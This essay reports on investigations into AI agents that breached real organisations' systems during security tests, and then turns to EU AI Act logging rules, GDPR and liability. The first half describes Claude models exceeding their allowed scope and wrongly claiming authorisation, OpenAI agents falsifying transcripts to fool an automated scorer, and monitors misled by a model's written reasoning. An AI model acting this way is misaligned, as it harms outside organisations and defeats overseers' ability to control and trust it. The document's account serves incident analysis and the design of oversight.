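An operator can keep a complete, untampered record without knowing what is in it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched stored transcripts of its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated to April. A fourth break-in, from January, was discovered in August.

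### Three incidents and a missed set

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions for these tests stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

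On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. They notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published their account on 30 July.

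The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the activity, and might never have found out about it if Anthropic had not read its own records. Rob Pike and Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, knew that an agent had done something to them, so they could complain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the July search as "agentic", meaning that an AI agent did the searching and chose where to look. Anthropic used this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which involved an early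 version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The count of 141,006 runs is therefore less complete than it sounds. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, so any run the search overlooked is missing from the total. A fixed query over a full inventory of runs may take longer to set up, but an auditor can compare the number of transcripts it covered with the number that exist. That comparison is much harder when an agent decides as it goes which files are relevant.

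In the overlooked transcript, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could not finish the task. It tried to end the run with a command, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and then tried to give up seven more times. Like Knight Capital's unread warnings, these clear signs of trouble were in the record, but nobody acted on them for about seven months.

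### The two-stage search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to security, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. Anthropic describes two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
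2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic had already found models exploiting various faults in their test environments without compromising any outside system.

People could not have read the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage themselves. At one minute per transcript, the reading would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person. A minute would be far too short, since the runs behind the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. Even when a model reads the transcripts, false alarms can overwhelm the staff who check its results. If Claude wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have 9,200 harmless ones to examine.

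The drawback of two stages is that their errors combine. If the first stage passes on a share $r_1$ of the real incidents and the second recognises a share $r_2$ of those, then

$$\text{share of incidents found} = r_1 \times r_2$$

With $r_1$ at 98% and $r_2$ at 90%, the search would find about 88% of incidents. A better reviewer cannot recover incidents that the first stage missed, so the first stage should select transcripts broadly. Searching for any web address is therefore sensible, even though most of the transcripts it selects will be harmless.

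Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but not much. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it began the search. It could test the search better by planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

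### What the models wrote and what they did

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The main evidence was that the models regularly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning.

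Anthropic withdrew this account in September, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. The correction affects who is responsible. If a model honestly mistook a real company for a simulated one, most of the blame belongs to whoever left the internet connection open, but its training was also at fault if it disregarded good evidence that the company was real.

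A harmful action does not settle this by itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may have had benign reasons for an action that looks bad, and calls the follow-up investigation "model forensics". Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on reading what the models did and wrote. They also used resampling, which tests a stated reason by changing the circumstances:

1. Researchers choose a point in the transcript shortly before an important decision.
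2. They edit the evidence that the model has just seen, for example to make it clearer that a system is real.
3. They run the model from that point many times.
4. They compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the edit.

The researchers tested whether Claude Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was simulated. When the model was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package, they added evidence against that belief, which should have made it act less often if the belief explained its actions. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route to publication only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way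 to publish the package in 22% of runs.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool call results without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently once it was deep into the task.

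If an investigator had asked the agent about its actions only once, the answer would have depended heavily on when and how the investigator asked. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions could affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to nearly zero later in the run, then jumped to about 40% after the software had condensed the earlier material for the second time. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

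Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. An agent's claim to have permission is therefore a poor substitute for a record of that permission. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

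Resampling also undermined an encouraging finding from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The July account was accurate, but a transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone.

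In longer reruns, another Claude model simulates the tool results, which may not resemble what a real system would return. The model being tested also still has its earlier harmful actions in its context, which may make it more likely to continue. Language models classified most of the output, and the researchers could not check all of it by hand. They have more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited runs than in any single percentage, which is reasonable because a flawed classifier should affect both sets of runs similarly.

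Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Because the tools can produce false descriptions, the company considers these results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers still trust written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

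To resample, an operator must also keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read up to the point being resampled. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can use it to check whether the quotations are fair, but they cannot repeat the resampling without access to the model. A company that rents a model would depend on the provider to keep the old version available.

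### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. One of these systems works offline, meaning that it reviews transcripts after the event. It consists of a Claude Opus 4.8 model, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and a second filter. Another, the "auto mode" classifier in the company's coding product, examines each action before it happens and can refuse it. The results differed widely between incidents:

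| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with the written reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions and would likely have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No published figure | Flagged nothing |
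| Auto mode, before each action | Would have blocked 66% | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as a reason to permit its actions. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input fixed the problem for Mythos 5, but the monitor would then have missed the internal research model's attack, because that model's actions alone did not alert it. The obvious response is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This roughly doubles the cost and produces more false alarms, but it prevents a model's reasoning from suppressing an alarm that its actions alone would raise.

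According to Anthropic, the live monitors it built after the July disclosure reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The company designed them in response to the same incidents, so this is limited evidence of how they would handle an attack that looks different. METR's experience suggests caution about monitors in general. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

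The way a developer trains a model can also make its written reasoning less informative. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. A monitor that relied on such a model's reasoning might detect fewer problems even if the model was causing just as many. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. When it later added live monitors to training, it modified them to avoid rewarding the model for evading them. An auditor who relies on written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which a transcript cannot show.

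### Live monitoring, later review and network records

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but poorly for finding a rare one. If the company had reviewed a random 5% of transcripts, it would have had a 5% chance of reading the one in which Mythos 5 published its package.

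Live monitoring would have had time to prevent that incident. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm at the first connection would have left more than 1,300 actions in which to stop the run. Reviewing the transcripts afterwards was too late for the organisations affected, but it allowed Anthropic to rerun the models, compare transcripts and revise its explanation, which a live monitor cannot do when it has to decide before each action.

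On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had added a live monitor to its tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. In September it added an offline classifier specifically for incidents like these, and said it would make its main offline monitor harder to mislead. It also tightened network isolation, which leaves fewer routes out for a monitor to watch.

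A person still has to respond correctly when a monitor raises an alarm. In its work on training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An operator could also record who dismissed each warning and why, and have a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

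Network records could have revealed the problem with much less interpretation. In the first stage of the wider search, Anthropic looked for web addresses in transcripts, trying to reconstruct from text what network equipment can record directly. In a test that should have no internet access, a single connection to an outside address shows that something is wrong, whatever the model wrote about it. In its July account, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

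Such records are most useful if the agent cannot alter them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they thought an automated scorer would read them, and they found a way to display a different command instead of the one they had run. The investigators found such falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A network log kept on separate equipment would still have recorded any connection that a disguised command made. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but METR argued in October that the tools for observing agents now need the same protection as other critical security systems.

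A network log still cannot show whether a connection was part of the task. To determine that, an investigator needs the transcript and a clear statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic's original instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They also said "you do not have internet access", which was a false description of the model's surroundings and not a ban on using the internet, so an auditor had no explicit rule against which to check the model's actions. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state which systems and actions are in scope and to phrase the limits as instructions. The partners should also use a monitor that has been given those limits to check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity together.

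### Who should investigate

Anthropic's staff had the transcripts and the models, knew how the tests worked, and found three incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. But they also had an interest in the outcome, since the July account blamed a faulty setup more than the company's models. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting that account itself, though few outsiders could have challenged it because the company held nearly all the evidence.

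Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while preparing to share transcripts with METR, so bringing in METR helped even before it had reached any conclusions. By 9 September, the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would also have employee-level access to the company's internal systems.

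METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates in late November included no report on the incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the investigation of OpenAI's agents that METR had published in August.

Access to evidence also does not guarantee the right to publish it. In a separate project, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted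 nothing. They expected different terms in future.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how much such terms matter. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI defined the scope and could redact non-public information. It first invited the team for two days, then twice more after they questioned how it had assembled the data and whether the data were complete. The team received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with legal powers, such as the SEC in the Knight Capital case, would not depend on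 companies' invitations.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators should have much more than transcripts and be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic's own findings support this, since the resampling that helped overturn its July account would have been impossible with the transcripts alone.

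The outside organisation can also run the tests and keep the transcripts itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in a separate evaluation of Mythos 5, in which it deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this publicly on 4 August. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, and the institute released an independent report alongside it. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's explanation with one from an organisation that had its own copy of the evidence.

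## The EU AI Act's logging duties and their limits

Anthropic could investigate its agents because it had chosen to keep their transcripts. The EU's AI Act will make record-keeping mandatory for some AI systems, though not before December 2027. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

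### What the law requires

The logging duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, credit assessment and employment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the product category. AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient does not count as a safety component.

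artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the main duty. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and the log has to capture events that are relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

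Article 12 gives these purposes but, for most systems, doesn't list the fields to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each output and the circumstances in which it was produced, so that staff can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and notice when performance drifts. It also recommends recording which data the model was trained on.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a police database. The log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Because the minimum covers input data only for matches, it keeps many passers-by out of the log. But it also leaves auditors without the failed searches they would need to check whether the system misses some groups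 of people more often than others.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is at least 181 days, so Microsoft's default of 180 days for Copilot's audit entries would be slightly too short for a high-risk use. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide by the company Bauer Group, gives the same minimum for deployers but wrongly presents the biometric fields as compulsory for every high-risk system.

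### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

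Some systems will remain exempt for longer under a grace period in Article 111(2), according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, a system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment product launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Vendors of agents often replace the underlying model, so an agent's exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

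The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Two draft standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1, which refers to it. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. By contrast, BSI, the British standards body, had published a finished standard on quality management for high-risk AI by late July, according to *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026).

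According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard covers common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, and is for use with a risk management system. VDE, a German engineering association, says the European draft also covers how to use risk management to identify the right events to log. Basing logging on risk management makes sense for a law that applies to both lifts and exam marking. But a provider who fails to foresee a risk may also fail to log the events that would reveal it.

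### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the supplier buys an agent to screen applicants for a sales job. The agent reads each application, searches the web for the applicant, scores them and rejects the lowest scorers. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, which might include converting CVs to a common format. But it never exempts a listed system that profiles people, and scoring applicants is profiling.

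The vendor, as provider, has to build the logging, and the supplier, as deployer, has to monitor the agent. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the agent rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028, that minimum would end on 10 July, and both companies might have deleted the entries by the time the applicant complained in September. They could be in breach if a recruitment tool's purpose calls for a longer period, but the Act does not specify one.

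The text leaves most of the details an auditor would want to interpretation:

| Evidence | What Article 12 specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Whether the log needs every web search and its results |
| Delegation chain | Nothing | Whether the log names the person who set the criteria and any other agents involved |
| Human review | Names of reviewers, for remote biometric identification only | Whether the log shows that a recruiter checked a rejection |
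| Tamper evidence | Nothing | Whether either company can prove that the entries are unchanged |
| Actions outside the vendor's software | Nothing | Whether every action must pass through a recorded route |

The case for logging the web searches is strong. A search could reveal that an applicant had been seriously ill, and the agent might then lower the score. That is a risk to a fundamental right, and a log that omits the search would do little to identify it. Still, the vendor could argue that its log of applications and scores is enough, and at present no finished standard contradicts that argument.

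*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together in high-risk settings, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors does not satisfy Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, faulty delegation and poor oversight, which such logs do not capture. For example, a recruiter who approved every rejection within two seconds could leave the same inputs and outputs as one who read each application carefully. The paper is persuasive about what an auditor needs, but its legal conclusion is less certain because Article 12 requires logging of events "relevant for" monitoring, and a provider, a regulator and a court could each interpret that phrase differently.

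There is another gap if the vendor's agent sends CVs to a second company's agent for analysis. That company may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. If so, Articles 19 and 26(6) do not cover its logs. Article 25 requires the vendor to agree in writing with most of its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The vendor could use that agreement to obtain the logs, but the Act does not set a retention period for them. It also does not require linked identifiers or accurate clocks, as US regulators do for the Consolidated Audit Trail.

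The Act's cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, concerns outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. A rejected applicant would worry more about the supplier editing its own log, and Article 12 contains no safeguard against that.

### An agent that answers email

None of these logging duties applies to the agent that sent the discount email. Answering a company's email is not on the Annex III list, so under the AI Act the supplier could run that agent without a log. The same is true of agents that thank programmers or propose code. MJ Rathbun's operator might not even count as a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

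The classification depends on what a system is used for, which can change even if the software does not. If the supplier's staff told the email agent to read job applications and recommend whom to interview, that use would be high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 12. The supplier would then be responsible for building logs into software that it may be unable to modify. A single sentence in the agent's instructions could change its purpose, so a careful operator would keep old versions of the instructions even for low-risk agents.

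This seriously limits the Act as a law for agents. An email agent can reveal secrets, agree to a contract or write to thousands of strangers even if its use is not one the Act lists. But a duty to log everything would also cover agents that book meetings, whose risks hardly justify the added storage and loss of privacy. A narrower rule could cover agents in any industry that spend money or make commitments to outsiders.

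### Advice that goes further than the law

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to that approach. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it after a scientific meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes itself as an agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document", so nobody has a legal duty to follow it. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles and divides the work as follows:

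- **Developers** build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.
- **Whoever runs the orchestration layer**, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps their records consistent across agents and organisations.

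This advice would cover both of the supplier's agents. It also makes someone responsible for the delegation chain, which the AI Act's logging articles do not. This allocation works best when one company coordinates all the agents. If the supplier's agent deals directly with a courier's agent, there may be no common orchestration layer, and the two companies still have to agree on who will link their records.

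Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording but does not mention tampering. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate European law when they say that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The other documents they cite on this point are OECD principles, a Chinese framework for AI safety, and Chinese security recommendations for OpenClaw.

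The companion report also describes systems that create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards. Permanent credentials are impractical for these agents, so each needs temporary ones. An auditor also needs to know who or what created each agent, because the agent may be gone by the time anyone asks. OpenAI addresses a different part of the identity problem by signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests. A website can check that a request came from that agent, but the signature alone does not show which customer was behind it.

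The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system, based on thresholds for performance and risk. A record of that decision would help an auditor establish who accepted the risk of releasing an agent. NIST has also consulted companies about agents and worked on tests of how easily attackers can hijack the agents. However, Bengio and colleagues cite no NIST guidance on what an agent's log should contain in their discussion of auditability.

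The documents differ in legal force and in whether they cover the email agent:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the supplier's email agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless its purpose becomes high-risk |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Binding now | Yes, for the personal data it handles |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1 | Voluntary, and still drafts in June | Only if the supplier chooses to use them |
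| Singapore Consensus | Advice | Yes |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Yes |

Proposed log formats such as the Agent Audit Trail draft have no legal force either. A customer could still bind a supplier to any of this advice by contract.

### What privacy law takes out of the log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to both agents' logs. The screening agent's log could hold names, CVs and details of illnesses. The email agent's log could hold staff messages, customers' addresses, confidential prices and passwords pasted into messages. Google's guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, treats logs as targets that need their own protection from attackers.

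Longer retention increases the damage from a leak. If the supplier receives 3,000 applications a month, a thief would get 18,000 applications from six months of full logs and 72,000 from two years.

The GDPR allows detailed logs but requires an organisation to limit personal data to what it needs for its purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Where the AI Act makes logging compulsory, that duty gives the operator a lawful reason to store the data. The operator of an email agent has no such duty, so it usually has to justify the log by its own interests, such as security or a defence against legal claims, and weigh those interests against the privacy of the people whose data the log contains.

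Data minimisation means recording only what the purpose requires. Two versions of an entry for the screening agent might look like this:

```
full       application 2291, CV attached, two-year gap
           for cancer treatment, score 41, rejected
minimised  application 2291, model version 7,
           score 41, rejected
```

The short entry shows what the agent did, but not whether the illness lowered the score. Even the full entry might not show this for one applicant. An auditor would have to compare many applicants with and without such gaps, which means using health data. The Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. In a 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The permission applies only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, so it supports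 a targeted bias test but not a permanent log of everyone's health.

Keeping the full text in a separate, restricted store hinders an auditor less, because the evidence still exists and the auditor only has to request it and wait. If the person who controls access is also under investigation, they can delay or refuse the request, so a second person outside their team should be able to grant access. The supplier should also log who opens the records.

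Restrictions matter to staff as well as customers, since a log of an agent's actions also records which emails each manager approved and how quickly. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). An employer could use approval records in the same way. Staff who expect this may give instructions by phone or in a private chat, and the log would then omit the request that led to the agent's action. A written promise to use the records only to investigate agents would reduce this problem if staff believed it.

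Redaction, which Aegis applies to card numbers, also suits passwords, because an auditor rarely needs to see them. It works badly for confidential prices, because removing the discount from the supplier's stored email would also have removed the evidence that the agent revealed it. Automatic redaction sometimes removes too much or too little, so an operator should record which rule made each redaction and test the rules on invented messages before relying on them.

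Deleting logged data protects people more completely than any other measure, but it also removes the most evidence from an audit. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. One reasonable schedule keeps the short entries for as long as anyone could sue, keeps the full text for six months, and suspends deletion as soon as a complaint arrives. However, if an applicant first complains in the eighth month, the full text will already have been deleted. The supplier could keep the full text longer for rejections than for routine messages about interview times, because people are much more likely to dispute a rejection.

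### Liability without a log

A court can make a company pay for what its agent did even if the company kept no record, which contradicts Nian and colleagues' claim that accountability is impossible without auditability. Air Canada's liability for its chatbot, for example, did not depend on an audit of the model. The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal to hold people and companies accountable for their agents' work also suggests that accountability is possible without auditability. Neely identifies the proposal as Recommendation 22 of a report tabled on 24 November 2026. It is one of more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

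To bring such a claim over the discount email, the rival whose terms leaked might need only its confidentiality agreement with the supplier and a copy of the email. It would not have to know which model wrote the message or whether a manager approved it. Nian and colleagues are wrong if accountability means only that somebody pays.

Their own definition is more demanding, since it includes determining whether an action complied with the rules. Even so, the email alone could prove a breach of confidentiality. Some evidence is necessary, but it doesn't always have to come from the operator's log.

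The rejected applicant is in a much weaker position, because a two-line rejection doesn't reveal whether an agent made the decision or why. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. Detecting discrimination may also require comparing many applicants, and the companies hold that information.

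Courts can partly compensate for missing evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else, and on what criteria. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to the information, but that a refusal to give any access to it could count towards a presumption of discrimination. The employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. That is difficult for an employer that has deleted all its records, so the ruling gives employers a reason to keep them. A rule that made the employer pay the same amount with or without records would give it less reason to keep them, particularly if they might show that it was at fault.

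Records also help establish how liability should be divided. The screening agent might have rejected the applicant because of the vendor's model, the supplier's criteria or a recruiter's careless approval. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised large technology companies' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks or prevent harm. Without a record of what the model received and returned, the supplier would struggle to show that the vendor should pay.

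Correcting wrongful decisions depends on records even when nobody disputes who should pay for them. Suppose the vendor discovers that one version of the agent penalised gaps for medical treatment, and that this version handled 2,000 of the supplier's 18,000 applications. If the log records version numbers, the supplier can reconsider those 2,000 applicants. Otherwise, it has to review all 18,000 or leave some people wrongly rejected. Compensating the one applicant who complained would not help the rest.
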